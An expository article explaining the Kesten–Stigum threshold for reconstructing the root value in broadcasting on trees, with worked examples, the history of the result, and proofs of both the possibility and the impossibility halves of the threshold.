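# The Kesten–Stigum threshold for broadcasting on trees

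## The broadcast process and the question of recovering the root

The Kesten–Stigum threshold is a condition in probability theory that concerns information passing down a branching tree. A random value starts at the root, the single node at the top, and each node passes its value to its children, with some chance of error each time. The question is whether an observer who sees only the values at the bottom, after many generations, can learn anything about the root. When there are two possible values and errors are equally likely in both directions, the answer depends on the number of children per node times the square of the correlation between parent and child. If this product exceeds 1, the values at the bottom keep some information about the root however deep the tree is. Otherwise, that information tends to zero as the depth increases.

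The condition is named after Harry Kesten and Bernt Stigum, who found it in 1966 while studying growing populations. The same process has since appeared in other fields under other names. *Broadcasting on Trees and the Ising Model* (Evans, Kenyon and colleagues, 2000) lists information theory, genetics and statistical mechanics. *Statistical mechanics of linear classification on hierarchical tree data* (2026) uses the process to generate artificial data. A simple classifier takes the bottom of a binary tree as input and predicts the root as the label.

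### The tree and the channel

If every node of a tree has d children and the tree stops after h generations, the last generation contains N = dʰ nodes, called the leaves. With three children per node, ten generations give 59,049 leaves.

The broadcast process assigns a value to every node of this tree. The root is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each child then takes its parent's value with probability 1 − ε and the opposite value with probability ε, where ε, the flip probability, lies between 0 and ½. Flips on different edges are independent. Information theorists call the rule that turns a parent's value into a child's a channel, and this one the binary symmetric channel.

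An equivalent description of the channel often makes arguments shorter. Each child copies its parent with probability ρ = 1 − 2ε and otherwise takes its value from a fair coin toss. The coin disagrees with the parent half the time, so the child differs from its parent with probability (1 − ρ)/2 = ε. At ε = 0.2, three in five children copy and two in five toss coins, so one in five differs from its parent. ρ is also the correlation between parent and child, which is the average product of their values.

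Correlations multiply along a path, so the average product of the root's value and the value of a leaf at depth h is ρʰ, and the leaf agrees with the root with probability (1 + ρʰ)/2. Külske (2017), in *Stochastic Processes on Trees*, uses this to show that the information a single leaf gives about the root vanishes as the tree deepens, however small the nonzero flip probability. At ε = 0.2 and ten generations, a leaf matches the root 50.3% of the time. Recovering the root from the leaves of a deep tree, if possible at all, therefore requires combining them.

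The process can also use more than two values. With q values, the channel is described by a q × q transition matrix M, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a parent with value i has a child with value j. An eigenvalue of M, a number by which M rescales some vector, now replaces ρ. Each row sums to 1, so M leaves the vector of all ones unchanged, and 1 is always an eigenvalue. Among the others, the one largest in absolute value is called the second eigenvalue, λ. It determines how fast the influence of the starting value decays along a chain of successive copies. For the two-valued channel, the rows of M are (1 − ε, ε) and (ε, 1 − ε), and M multiplies the vector (1, −1) by 1 − 2ε, so λ = ρ.

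The Potts channel extends the symmetric channel to q values. A child copies its parent with probability λ and otherwise draws uniformly from all q values, so it matches its parent with probability λ + (1 − λ)/q. Mossel, Sly and Sohn (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees*, define the process by this formula, which also works when λ is negative and children tend to differ from their parents. At the extreme, λ = −1/(q − 1), no child repeats its parent's value, so the process produces a random proper colouring of the tree.

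### What counts as recovering the root

An observer who sees every leaf, and who knows the shape of the tree and ε, must guess the root's value. If a method succeeds with probability (1 + b)/2, then b is its advantage over chance, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for certainty. Let B be the advantage of the best possible method on a tree of depth h. B cannot increase with depth, because an observer who sees one generation can simulate the next. Reconstruction is possible when B stays above some fixed positive number at every depth. A method that is right 51% of the time at every depth is enough.

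Let P₊ be the distribution of the leaf values when the root is +1, and P₋ their distribution when the root is −1. Liu (2025), in *The First & Second Moment Methods*, proves that the best advantage B equals the total variation distance between P₊ and P₋, and most proofs rely on this equality. The total variation distance is half the sum, over all possible leaf patterns, of the absolute difference between the pattern's two probabilities. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no pattern in common.

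A guessing method is defined by the set A of patterns for which the observer answers +1. The answer is right with probability P₊(A) if the root is +1, and with probability 1 − P₋(A) if it is −1. Averaging the two and solving for the advantage gives b = P₊(A) − P₋(A). This difference is largest when A contains every pattern that is more likely under P₊ and none that is more likely under P₋. Both distributions sum to 1, so for this A the surplus of P₊ inside A equals the surplus of P₋ outside it, and each is half of the total absolute difference. Choosing between answers at random does not help, because it averages over methods of this kind.

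For larger alphabets, Mossel's *Survey: Information flow on trees* calls the problem solvable when the total variation distance stays bounded away from zero for at least one pair of root values. One of several equivalent conditions it lists is that, for a uniformly random root, the best guess succeeds with probability above 1/q by a margin that does not vanish.

### A tree with three leaves

A tree of depth 1 with three children has eight leaf patterns, but only the number of +1 leaves matters, because patterns with the same number are equally likely. At ε = 0.2 the probabilities are as follows.

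| Leaves with value +1 | If the root is +1 | If the root is −1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.008 | +0.504 |
| 2 | 0.384 | 0.096 | +0.288 |
| 1 | 0.096 | 0.384 | −0.288 |
| 0 | 0.008 | 0.512 | −0.504 |

The positive differences add up to B = 0.792. For general ρ, the same sum is B = (3ρ − ρ³)/2. The best rule is to answer with the majority, which is right 89.6% of the time, compared with 80% for an observer who sees only one child. The table also shows that three +1 leaves make it 98.5% likely that the root is +1, while two +1 leaves and one −1 leaf make it 80% likely.

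Deeper trees have too many leaf patterns to go through one by one. Nine leaves have 512 possible patterns, and twenty-seven have more than 130 million. Belief propagation avoids listing them by working upwards from the leaves. At each node, it computes the probability of each value given the leaves below, using only the corresponding probabilities at the node's children and the noise level of the channel. At the root, this gives the exact probability of each value given all the leaves, and guessing the more likely value attains the best advantage B. Huang and Mossel (2025) point out in *Optimal Low Degree Hardness for Broadcasting on Trees* that the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of leaves.

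Because belief propagation passes probabilities upwards, the arrangement of the leaves can matter more than which sign is in the majority. If, again at ε = 0.2, a tree of depth 2 has nine leaves in the family groups (+, +, +), (+, −, −) and (+, −, −), then +1 leaves outnumber −1 leaves by five to four, but belief propagation gives the root a 54% probability of being −1. The first group is almost conclusive evidence that its parent is +1, but that parent may have flipped from the root's value, and the other two groups both favour −1.

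### The threshold

For the two-valued symmetric channel on the d-ary tree, reconstruction is possible if dρ² > 1 and impossible if dρ² ≤ 1. The critical flip probability is ½ − 1/(2√d), which is about 14.6% for two children per node, 21.1% for three and 34.2% for ten. The three-child tree with 20% flips is therefore just above the threshold, with dρ² = 1.08. With 25% flips, dρ² is 0.75 and reconstruction is impossible.

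The condition reflects two opposing effects of increasing the depth h: the number of leaves grows as dʰ, while the correlation of each leaf with the root shrinks as ρʰ. If the root is +1, each leaf has an average value of ρʰ, so the expected sum of the leaf values is dʰρʰ. If the leaves were independent coin tosses, their sum would have a random scatter of about √(dʰ). The ratio of the expected sum to this scatter is (ρ√d)ʰ, which grows with depth when dρ² > 1 and shrinks when dρ² < 1. For the three-child tree after ten generations, this scatter is 243, while the expected sum is 357 with 20% flips and 58 with 25% flips.

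This is a heuristic. Leaves with a recent common ancestor are far from independent, and a proof that the sum works above the threshold has to account for this dependence. A proof of impossibility below the threshold has to rule out every other method too.

The correlation enters squared, so the transition is at dρ² = 1 rather than dρ = 1. Liu considers the leaves that an unbroken chain of copying connects to the root. These leaves hold the root's value for certain, and there are (dρ)ʰ of them on average. When dρ < 1, the chains die out. For ρ between 1/d and 1/√d, the expected number of faithful copies grows without limit, but the root is still unrecoverable because the observer cannot tell the copies from the far more numerous leaves whose values came from later coin tosses. For example, the three-child tree with 25% flips has an average of 58 faithful copies among 59,049 leaves.

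For general channels the condition becomes d|λ|² = 1, where λ may be complex. In *Reconstruction on trees and spin glass transition*, Mézard and Montanari describe this threshold as the limit for methods that use only the census, the number of leaves holding each value. With larger alphabets, a method that also uses the leaves' positions can sometimes succeed below the threshold.

### Origins in populations, inheritance and magnetism

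Kesten and Stigum studied branching processes with several types, not the problem of guessing the root. In these processes, each member of a population has a type and leaves a random number of offspring of various types. The broadcast process is the special case where every member has d offspring and its type is its value. Their 1966 limit theorems describe how many members of each type a late generation contains, after suitable rescaling. Mossel explains that the limiting distribution of these rescaled counts depends on the type of the first ancestor when d|λ|² > 1, but is the same for every ancestor when d|λ|² < 1.

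Biologists studied the process as a model of inheritance. Each node represents an individual or a species, its value represents a trait, and a flip represents a mutation. The leaves are the living population, from which one tries to infer the ancestor's trait. Huang and Mossel trace this work to papers by Neyman in 1971, Farris in 1973 and Cavender in 1978.

The process appeared in physics as the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism in which every node has a spin of +1 or −1 and neighbouring spins tend to agree. The probability of a configuration is proportional to exp(βS), where S is the sum of the products of neighbouring spins and β is the inverse temperature. On a tree, this is the broadcast process with β = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), so a higher temperature corresponds to more flips.

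Physicists asked whether the distribution on an infinite tree is extremal, meaning that it is not a mixture of other distributions that obey the same local rule. Evans and colleagues explain that it is extremal exactly when reconstruction fails. In 1975 Frank Spitzer wrongly claimed that the distribution is extremal at every temperature, which would have made the root unrecoverable at any noise level above zero. Higuchi (1977), in *Remarks on the Limiting Gibbs States on a (d+1)-Tree*, reported a counterexample by T. Kamae. Kamae showed that the correlation between the central spin and the sum of the spins at a given distance from it stays above a positive constant at every distance, provided that d(2p − 1)² > 1, where p is the probability that two neighbouring spins agree. Since 2p − 1 is ρ, this is the condition dρ² > 1.

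Moore and Snell made the link to the 1966 theorems slightly later, in *A branching process showing a phase transition* (1979), where they derived the magnet's behaviour from the theory of branching processes. According to Evans and colleagues, Moore and Snell also noted that the range of ρ from 1/d to 1/√d remained open, because a better method might succeed there even though the sum fails. Bleher, Ruiz and Zagrebnov proved in 1995 that no method can recover the root in that range.

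## Why leaf counts reveal the root above the threshold

Proving that the leaf sum gives information about the root above the threshold requires the sum's true variance, including the dependence between leaves that the coin-toss heuristic ignores. Liu computes this variance by grouping pairs of leaves by their last common ancestor.

### The variance of the leaf sum

Let S be the sum of the N = dʰ leaf values. Its mean is (dρ)ʰ if the root is +1 and −(dρ)ʰ if the root is −1. Averaged over both cases, the mean is zero, so the variance of S is the average of S². This equals the sum, over all ordered pairs of leaves, of the average product of their values.

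If the last common ancestor of two different leaves lies k generations above them, the path between the leaves has 2k edges, k up to the ancestor and k down. Correlations multiply along a path, so the average product of the two leaves' values is ρ²ᵏ.

It remains to count the pairs. The ancestor k generations above a given leaf has dᵏ leaves below it. Of these, dᵏ⁻¹ descend from the same child of that ancestor as the given leaf, so they share a closer ancestor with it. The other (d − 1)dᵏ⁻¹ leaves are its partners at distance k. Each leaf paired with itself contributes 1. Adding everything up gives

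Var(S) = dʰ [1 + (d − 1)ρ² (1 + dρ² + (dρ²)² + … + (dρ²)ʰ⁻¹)].

The square in the threshold comes from this series. Going up one more generation multiplies the number of a leaf's relatives by d, but it also adds two edges to the path to them, which multiplies their correlation with the leaf by ρ². If dρ² < 1, the correlation falls faster than the number of relatives grows, so the series converges. The variance is then approximately N(1 − ρ²)/(1 − dρ²), and the scatter grows at the same rate as for independent leaves.

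If dρ² > 1, the most distantly related leaves contribute the most to the variance, which grows in proportion to dʰ(dρ²)ʰ. This equals (dρ)²ʰ, the square of the mean, so signal and scatter grow at the same rate. The coin-toss heuristic gives the right threshold, but above it the heuristic wrongly implies that the ratio of signal to scatter increases without limit and that the root becomes certain.

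*A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits* (Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues, 2026) uses the excess variance over independent leaves to measure how coherent a generated sequence is as a whole. In one of its settings, with three children per node, eight generations and ρ = 0.9, the formula gives a variance nearly 1,400 times that of 6,561 independent coin tosses.

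### From the variance to a guess

Evans and colleagues use a comparison of mean and variance to bound the advantage. Let m(S) be the probability that the root is +1 given S, minus the probability that it is −1 given S. If an observer who knows only S guesses the more likely root value, the advantage over chance is the average of |m(S)|.

Now multiply S by the root's value. The product has mean (dρ)ʰ whichever value the root has. Since m(S) is also the average root value given S, the product m(S)·S has the same mean. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the squared average of a product is at most the product of the two average squares. Here it gives

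(dρ)²ʰ ≤ (average of m(S)²) × Var(S).

Because m(S) lies between −1 and 1, its square is never larger than its absolute value. The advantage is therefore at least (dρ)²ʰ/Var(S). Inserting the variance and letting h grow, this ratio decreases to

(dρ² − 1)/((d − 1)ρ²)

when dρ² > 1. The limit is positive, which proves the positive half of the threshold theorem.

The best way to guess the root from the sum is a majority vote, but this needs proof. The root and the sum are positively correlated, yet some positive total could still be more likely when the root is −1. Evans and colleagues rule this out one generation at a time. In a generation with at least as many +1 nodes as −1 nodes, they pair each child of a −1 node with a child of a +1 node. The pair's sum has the same distribution as a variable that is zero with probability ρ² and otherwise the sum of two fair ±1 coins. Each unpaired child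 is either a copy of its +1 parent or a fair coin. The next generation's total is therefore distributed as a nonnegative number plus a sum of fair coins, so a total of +k is at least as likely as −k. By induction, the same inequality holds at the leaves when the root is +1.

The following table compares binary trees with flip rates of 10% (ρ = 0.8) and 20% (ρ = 0.6), which are on either side of the critical rate of about 14.6%. The means are for a root of +1, the standard deviation is the square root of Var(S), and the bound is the square of their ratio.

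| Depth | Leaves | Mean, ρ = 0.8 | Standard deviation | Bound on advantage | Mean, ρ = 0.6 | Standard deviation | Bound on advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 10.5 | 14.5 | 0.523 | 2.5 | 8.1 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 110 | 162 | 0.459 | 6.2 | 48 | 0.017 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 12,089 | 18,240 | 0.439 | 38 | 1,548 | 0.0006 |

At ρ = 0.8, dρ² is 1.28 and the bound converges to 0.28/0.64 = 0.4375, so a majority vote is right at least 71.9% of the time at every depth. At ρ = 0.6, dρ² is 0.72. The mean still grows, but it is about an eighth of the standard deviation after ten generations and about a fortieth after twenty.

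### Flips near the root

Extra generations of leaves do not make the root certain, because they cannot average out a flip near the top. This is easiest to see from the scatter of S around its mean for a known root. Divided by the squared mean, that variance is

R = (1 − ρ²) [1/(dρ²) + 1/(dρ²)² + … + 1/(dρ²)ʰ],

where the term with power k comes from the edges of generation k. On the binary tree with ρ = 0.8, the two edges below the root contribute 0.28, the next four 0.22 and the next eight 0.17. These fourteen edges account for more than half of the limiting total of 1.29, however many leaves lie below them.

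Evans and colleagues interpret R as an electrical resistance. Each edge of generation k becomes a resistor with resistance (1 − ρ²)/ρ²ᵏ. The edges within a generation act in parallel and successive generations act in series, so R is the resistance between the root and the leaves. The bound on the advantage becomes 1/(1 + R). For the regular tree, this equals the ratio found above.

This version also covers irregular trees. When some branches are more crowded than others, the leaves on the crowded branches largely repeat the same information, and a plain majority gives them too much weight. Weighting each leaf by the electrical current that reaches it, divided by the leaf's correlation with the root, corrects this. Among weighted sums with the right mean, this one has the smallest variance. On an infinite tree, the branching number replaces d. If each edge of the tree is kept at random with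 probability p, infinite connected pieces survive once p exceeds a critical value, and the branching number is 1 divided by that value. Weighted majority succeeds whenever the branching number times ρ² exceeds 1.

### Majorities taken level by level

On a tree with three children per node, summing all the leaves at once works for flip rates up to 21.1%. Recursive majority, which assigns each parent the majority value of its children and repeats this up to the root, works only below 1/6, or 16.7%. It loses information because each step discards the margin of the vote, so a parent gets the same value from a three-to-nothing vote as from a two-to-one vote.

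Parsimony, a method from evolutionary biology, has a similar weakness. It assigns the inner nodes the values that require the fewest flips. As Evans and colleagues recount, Steel proved that on the binary tree parsimony stops giving information about the root once the flip rate reaches 12.5%. A simple count still works between 12.5% and 14.6%. Mossel considered methods that store a single bit at each node but may look several generations down before setting it. The best of these takes the majority of the descendants that many generations down, but it still stops working at a lower flip rate than the full sum does.

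Majority voting over all leaves is in general less accurate than belief propagation, but Roch (2012), in *Kesten-Stigum bound*, notes that the two methods have the same threshold for two-valued symmetric signals. On binary trees, *Statistical mechanics of linear classification on hierarchical tree data* finds little difference between their accuracy at any noise level. In very deep trees, the difference disappears when flips are rare, where both methods are nearly perfect, and at the threshold, where both fail.

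### Why the threshold is not dρ = 1

The vertices connected to the root by unbroken chains of copying form a branching process in which each vertex has dρ successors on average. This process is certain to die out if dρ ≤ 1 and may survive forever if dρ > 1, so dρ = 1 is the threshold above which copies of the root's value can keep reaching the leaves however deep the tree is.

The binary tree with ρ = 0.6 is past this point, since dρ = 1.2. The probability q that the chains eventually die out satisfies q = (0.4 + 0.6q)², because each of the two children must either fail to copy, with probability 0.4, or copy and start chains that die out later, with probability 0.6q. The correct solution is the smaller one, q = 4/9, so in 56% of these trees some leaves at every depth are perfect copies of the root.

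These copies are hard to find because the results of coin tosses are copied too. When a node ignores its parent and tosses a coin, every leaf that inherits the result through an unbroken chain of copying shares it. The leaves therefore fall into clusters, each with its own random sign, and the root's cluster is just one of many. After ten generations, it contains about six of the 1,024 leaves on average, while the sum of all the leaves' signs is typically about 48 above or below zero. Once dρ² exceeds 1, the root's cluster is large enough, on average, to stand out against the combined fluctuations of the rest.

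The condition dρ = 1 marks the transition for a different question, which is whether leaves that all happened to be +1 would remain informative about the root however deep the tree is. Evans and colleagues explain that they would when dρ > 1, but that their effect vanishes in the limit when dρ < 1. On the binary tree, this transition occurs at a flip probability of 25%. Between 14.6% and 25%, an all-plus set of leaves would be informative about the root, but the leaves that the process typically produces are not.

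### The limit of the normalised sum

Above the threshold, the sum divided by (dρ)ʰ has a limiting distribution. Given the current generation, the expected value of this normalised sum in the next generation equals its current value. A sequence with this property is called a martingale, and a martingale with bounded variance converges. The normalised sum in each tree therefore converges to its own limit, which is largely determined by the first few generations.

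Let c be the limit multiplied by the root's value, so that positive values of c favour the correct answer. On the binary tree, the two halves below the root are smaller versions of the whole, which gives the equation

c = (η₁c′ + η₂c″)/(2ρ), in distribution.

Here c′ and c″ are independent copies of c, and η₁ and η₂ are independent signs that equal −1 with probability ε. The equation does not determine the scale of c, but the normalisation sets its mean to 1. Squaring both sides and averaging gives 4ρ²E[c²] = 2E[c²] + 2ρ², where E denotes the average. So E[c²] = ρ²/(2ρ² − 1), and subtracting the squared mean gives a variance of (1 − ρ²)/(2ρ² − 1). At ρ = 0.8 this is 1.29, the same value as R.

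Higher powers of the equation give the higher moments, which show that c is not normally distributed. *Statistical mechanics of linear classification on hierarchical tree data* reports that the skewness of c is negative at every noise level between zero and the threshold, so c has a longer tail on the side of wrong answers. At ρ = 0.8 the skewness is −0.32, but the fourth moment almost exactly matches that of a normal distribution, so a test based on the fourth moment alone would miss the difference.

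The central limit theorem, which makes sums of many small independent contributions approximately normal, does not apply because a few edges at the top of the tree make large contributions. The effect is clearest when flips are rare. At ε = 0.01, a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as c would fall below zero less than once in a million trials, but the majority vote is wrong in at least 1% of trees. If exactly one of the two edges below the root flips, which happens in almost 2% of trees, the two halves carry opposite signals of equal strength, and the vote is right only half the time.

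As the flip rate approaches the threshold from below, the terms of R become nearly equal, so the scatter comes from many generations instead of the first few. The variance of c then grows without limit, and the shape of its distribution approaches the normal curve.

### How fast finite trees approach the limit

In a tree of depth h above the threshold, the variance of the normalised sum for a known root falls short of its limit by a fraction (dρ²)⁻ʰ. On the binary tree with ρ = 0.8, this shortfall is 8.5% after ten generations and drops below 1% after nineteen, when the tree has about half a million leaves. At a flip rate of 14%, just below the critical 14.6%, the shortfall takes 128 generations to drop below 1%, by which point the tree would have about 3 × 10³⁸ leaves.

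Shallow trees therefore understate how hard it is to recover the root in the limit. At ρ = 0.8, with ties broken by a coin toss, the majority vote errs 10.0% of the time after one generation, 12.2% after two and 13.6% after three. The error eventually approaches about 19%. A normal approximation with the limiting mean and variance predicts this limit fairly well at this noise level, despite the skewness.

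Exactly at the threshold, every generation contributes the same amount, 1 − 1/d, to R, so R grows in proportion to the depth h instead of converging. For the binary tree R = h/2, so the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation for a known root is √(2/h). This ratio is 0.45 after ten generations, 0.32 after twenty and 0.14 after a hundred. It tends to zero, but only as 1/√h, and h is the logarithm of the number of leaves, so even a very large tree at the threshold retains a visible trace of its root.

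The same slow decay blurs the transition in simulations. A tree with N leaves behaves much as it would at the threshold if its flip rate is within about 1/(4√2 log₂N) of the critical value. For a million leaves, this range is roughly 13.8% to 15.5%.

### What Kesten and Stigum proved

In textbooks on branching processes, "Kesten–Stigum theorem" usually refers to a result about growth. In a population with several types, the vector of type counts, divided by the expected growth factor, converges to fixed proportions multiplied by a random number W. Athreya's *A Simple Proof of a Result of Kesten and Stigum* restates the condition under which W can be positive, which depends on how often individuals have extremely large families. In the broadcast process every family has exactly d members, so W is constant. The theorem then implies only that the fraction of +1 leaves approaches one half, whatever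 the root's value.

The threshold comes from Kesten and Stigum's results on deviations from these proportions. *Martingale Central Limit Theorems and Asymptotic Estimation Theory for Multitype Branching Processes* (Asmussen and Keiding, 1977) sets out three cases, drawing on their work and on later papers. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix of expected numbers of offspring of each type, for a parent of each type, is the growth rate of the population. Another eigenvalue governs the growth of an imbalance between types, and the three cases depend on whether its square is greater than, equal to or less than the growth rate.

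For the two-valued broadcast process, this matrix is d times the channel's transition matrix, so its eigenvalues are d and dρ. The sum S is the imbalance between +1 and −1 leaves. Comparing (dρ)² with d is the same as comparing dρ² with 1.

| Case | Typical size of S | Limit after dividing by this size |
|---|---|---|
| dρ² > 1 | (dρ)ʰ | Not normal; its mean has the sign of the root |
| dρ² = 1 | √(h·dʰ) | Normal with mean zero, whatever the root |
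| dρ² < 1 | √(dʰ) | Normal with mean zero, whatever the root |

The variance formula gives the same three growth rates. Above the threshold, an early imbalance grows faster than the new randomness added in each generation, so the ancestor's type permanently affects the counts. Below the threshold, recent generations supply most of the randomness, so the central limit theorem applies.

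## Why no method works below the threshold for two-valued signals

Below the threshold, the sum of the leaves stops giving information about the root, but a method that also uses the leaves' positions might still succeed. Belief propagation attains the best possible advantage B, so showing that it fails is enough to rule out every method.

Let M be the root's average value given all the leaves, which is the probability that the root is +1 minus the probability that it is −1. (From here on, M no longer stands for the transition matrix.) M depends on the leaf pattern and lies between −1 and 1. The best guess is the sign of M, and its advantage B is the average of |M|. Since M² is at most |M|, and the squared average of |M| is at most the average of M²,

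E[M²] ≤ B ≤ √E[M²].

The root's value is therefore lost exactly when E[M²] tends to zero as the tree deepens. The proof uses E[M²] because it is easier to track from one generation to the next than the average of |M|.

### The belief propagation formula

The recursion for M has one rule for edges and one for nodes.

For the edge rule, suppose a child's average value, given the leaves below it, is m. If the child's value were known, the parent's average value would be ρ times that value. The leaves below the child depend on the parent only through the child, so the parent's average value given those leaves is ρm. This number is the child's message to its parent.

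For the node rule, suppose that two branches, taken separately, give the same node average values x and y. The first branch makes the odds of +1 against −1 equal to (1 + x)/(1 − x), and the second makes them (1 + y)/(1 − y). Without any leaves the odds are even, and the branches are independent given the node's value, so the odds multiply. Converting the product back into an average value gives

(x + y)/(1 + xy).

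Further branches join one at a time by the same formula.

Both rules apply to the earlier example with nine leaves and ε = 0.2. The family groups are (+, +, +), (+, −, −) and (+, −, −), and each leaf's message to its parent is +0.6 or −0.6. In a group with one plus and two minuses, a +0.6 and a −0.6 cancel, which leaves −0.6. In the all-plus group, the three messages combine to 0.97. Multiplying these results by ρ gives the messages to the root, 0.58, −0.36 and −0.36, which combine to −0.089. The root is therefore −1 with probability 1.089/2, or 54%.

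### The contraction proof

The proof below comes from *The Kesten-Stigum Reconstruction Bound Is Tight for Roughly Symmetric Binary Channels* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2008) and is considerably shorter than the first proofs of impossibility. Roch gives a short version for the binary tree.

We write zₕ for E[M²] on a tree of depth h, and E₊ for the average over trees whose root is +1. By Bayes' rule, a leaf pattern is 1 + M times as likely when the root is +1 as it is overall. Hence E₊[M] = E[M(1 + M)] = E[M] + E[M²], which equals zₕ because E[M] = 0. We can therefore compute zₕ as E₊[M], which is much easier to get from the recursion than an average of squares.

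For one child of the root, let m be its average value given the leaves below it, and let a = ρm be its message. The tree below the child has depth h − 1, so m averages zₕ₋₁ when the child is +1 and −zₕ₋₁ when it is −1. If the root is +1, the child's average value is ρ, so E₊[m] = ρzₕ₋₁ and E₊[a] = ρ²zₕ₋₁. One factor of ρ reflects how often the child follows the root, and the other is the discount applied in belief propagation because it is unknown when the child does so.

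The square of m has the same distribution whether the child is +1 or −1, so E₊[m²] = zₕ₋₁ and E₊[a²] = ρ²zₕ₋₁. The message and its square therefore have the same average, which we call u.

On the binary tree, the root receives two messages a and b, and M = (a + b)/(1 + ab). Multiplying out and substituting the equation into itself once gives

M = a + b − a²b − ab² + a²b²M.

The last term is at most a²b², because M ≤ 1. Given the root, a and b are independent, so averages of products are products of averages. Averaging over trees with root +1 gives

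zₕ ≤ 2u − 2u² + u² = 2ρ²zₕ₋₁ − ρ⁴zₕ₋₁².

For d children, the same calculation adds one branch at a time. Combining branches with averages u and v gives at most u + v − uv, or 1 − (1 − u)(1 − v), and so

zₕ ≤ 1 − (1 − ρ²zₕ₋₁)ᵈ ≤ dρ²zₕ₋₁.

At depth 0 the observer sees the root itself, so z₀ = 1. After h generations, E[M²] is at most (dρ²)ʰ and B is at most (dρ²)ʰᐟ². Below the threshold, both shrink exponentially with depth.

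For the binary tree with ρ = 0.6, each generation multiplies E[M²] by at most 0.72. The next table uses the sharper upper bound, which includes the squared term. The lower bound is the one already found for the leaf sum. It also applies to E[M²] because the full leaf pattern is at least as informative as the leaf sum.

| Depth | Lower bound on E[M²] | Upper bound on E[M²] | Upper limit on any method's success rate |
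|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.095 | 0.122 | 67.5% |
| 10 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 57.5% |
| 20 | 0.0006 | 0.0008 | 51.5% |

At this noise level, the two bounds are close at every depth, so the proof's bound is nearly tight and the leaves' positions add little information beyond their sum.

*Broadcasting on trees near criticality* (Gu, Roozbehani and Polyanskiy, 2020) derives the same recursion in a way that explains its form. It replaces the information from each child's leaves with a simpler observation, which reveals the child's value with probability zₕ₋₁ and otherwise reveals nothing. This replacement never lowers E[M²] at the root. An edge with correlation ρ then acts like an edge that works with probability ρ² and otherwise transmits nothing, and 1 − (1 − ρ²zₕ₋₁)ᵈ is the probability that at least one of the d branches transmits information to the root. E[M²] is thus at most the probability that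 the root stays connected to the leaves when each edge survives with probability ρ². This probability tends to zero as the tree gets deeper whenever dρ² ≤ 1, which is a weaker condition than the dρ ≤ 1 needed for unbroken chains of copying to die out.

The recursion also limits how accurate any method can be above the threshold. On the binary tree with ρ = 0.8, its upper bound on E[M²] converges to 0.684, so no method is right more than 91.4% of the time on very deep trees. A majority vote on these trees is right about 81% of the time.

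### Where the proof uses symmetry

The proof uses symmetry to show that m² has the same distribution for both values of the child. By Bayes' rule, the average of m² given that the child is +1 is E[m²] + E[m³]. In the symmetric model, reversing every leaf turns m into −m and leaves the probability of the pattern unchanged, so E[m³] = 0. Without this cancellation, the recursion for an asymmetric channel has extra terms of the same order as the helpful −ρ⁴zₕ₋₁². Borgs and colleagues prove that the threshold stays exact if the asymmetry is small enough, but it can fail for strongly asymmetric channels. It can also fail for signals with three or more values, where the posterior is a list of probabilities rather than a single number whose sign can be reversed.

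Gu (2026), in *Exact reconstruction thresholds on hypertrees over a symmetric binary alphabet*, explains that such proofs generally use a measure of information that is multiplied by at most λ² along every edge and, where branches meet, is at most the sum of the branches' contributions. For symmetric two-valued signals, E[M²] meets both requirements. In Gu's models, a parent's value passes to a whole group of children at once, and this step can shrink the information slightly less than the proof requires.

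Gu compensates by using a tighter bound in the other step, where combining d branches gives at most 1 − (1 − u)ᵈ, which is less than du. This proves that the corresponding threshold is exact for groups of two or three children. For groups of six or more, it is not exact when the correlation is weak, even though the signal still has two symmetric values. The proof on ordinary trees therefore also relies on siblings receiving their values independently.

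### Exactly at the threshold

When dρ² = 1, only the squared term makes the bound decrease. On the binary tree the recursion becomes zₕ ≤ zₕ₋₁ − zₕ₋₁²/4. Taking reciprocals, 1/zₕ is at least 1/zₕ₋₁ + 1/4, so E[M²] is at most 4/(h + 4). The leaf sum gives a lower bound of 2/(h + 2). Information about the root still vanishes as h grows, but E[M²] decays only as 1/h, whereas below the threshold it decays exponentially.

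After 100 generations, these bounds still allow a success rate of almost 60%. The upper bound on the success rate falls to 51% only after about 10,000 generations, whereas at ρ = 0.6 it is close to 51% after 20. Liu states the rate 1/h for the advantage, but the argument gives this rate for E[M²]. Since the advantage can be as large as the square root of E[M²], the argument gives a rate of 1/√h for the advantage.

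### Just above the threshold

Let τ be the amount by which the flip probability lies below its critical value. On very deep trees, E[M²] is proportional to τ when τ is small. E[M²] alone does not determine how often the best guess is right. If a small fraction of trees, proportional to τ, revealed the root with near certainty and the others revealed nothing, the advantage over random guessing would be proportional to τ. If almost every tree gave weak evidence, with |M| around √τ, the advantage would be proportional to √τ, which is much larger.

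Gu and colleagues conjectured that the second description is correct for binary trees. They also conjectured a value of (4√2/ln 2)τ, or about 8.16τ bits, for the mutual information between root and leaves, which is the average amount by which the leaves reduce uncertainty about the root. They proved that the coefficient of τ lies between 8.16 and 14.21. Their evidence for the lower end came from a numerical computation that tracked the distribution of messages on a grid of 1,024 points, rounding so that the results were bounds on the true values. The same computation gave an exponent of 0.504 for the advantage, close to the ½ of a square root.

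Both conjectures are now theorems. Yu and Polyanskiy, in *Broadcasting on Trees Near Criticality*, proved them for every d, with explicit constants. They work with the log-likelihood ratio L = ln((1 + M)/(1 − M)), which is close to 2M when M is small. As τ tends to zero, L/√τ approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 16d√d/(d − 1). The error probability of the best method is then approximately

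½ − √(2d√d/(π(d − 1))) · √τ,

and the mutual information is approximately 2d√d/(d − 1) · τ in natural units, which for d = 2 equals the conjectured 8.16τ bits. On the binary tree, the error probability is about ½ − 1.34√τ. At a flip rate of 14%, where τ is 0.0064, the best method errs about 39% of the time, and the leaves hold about 0.05 bits of information about the root.

The normal distribution arises because messages are weak near the threshold. For weak messages, the product xy in the combination formula is negligible, so belief propagation amounts to addition. At each generation up the tree, it adds d independent copies of L, each multiplied by about 1/√d. Over k generations, L becomes a sum of dᵏ small terms divided by √(dᵏ), which is the kind of sum the central limit theorem describes.

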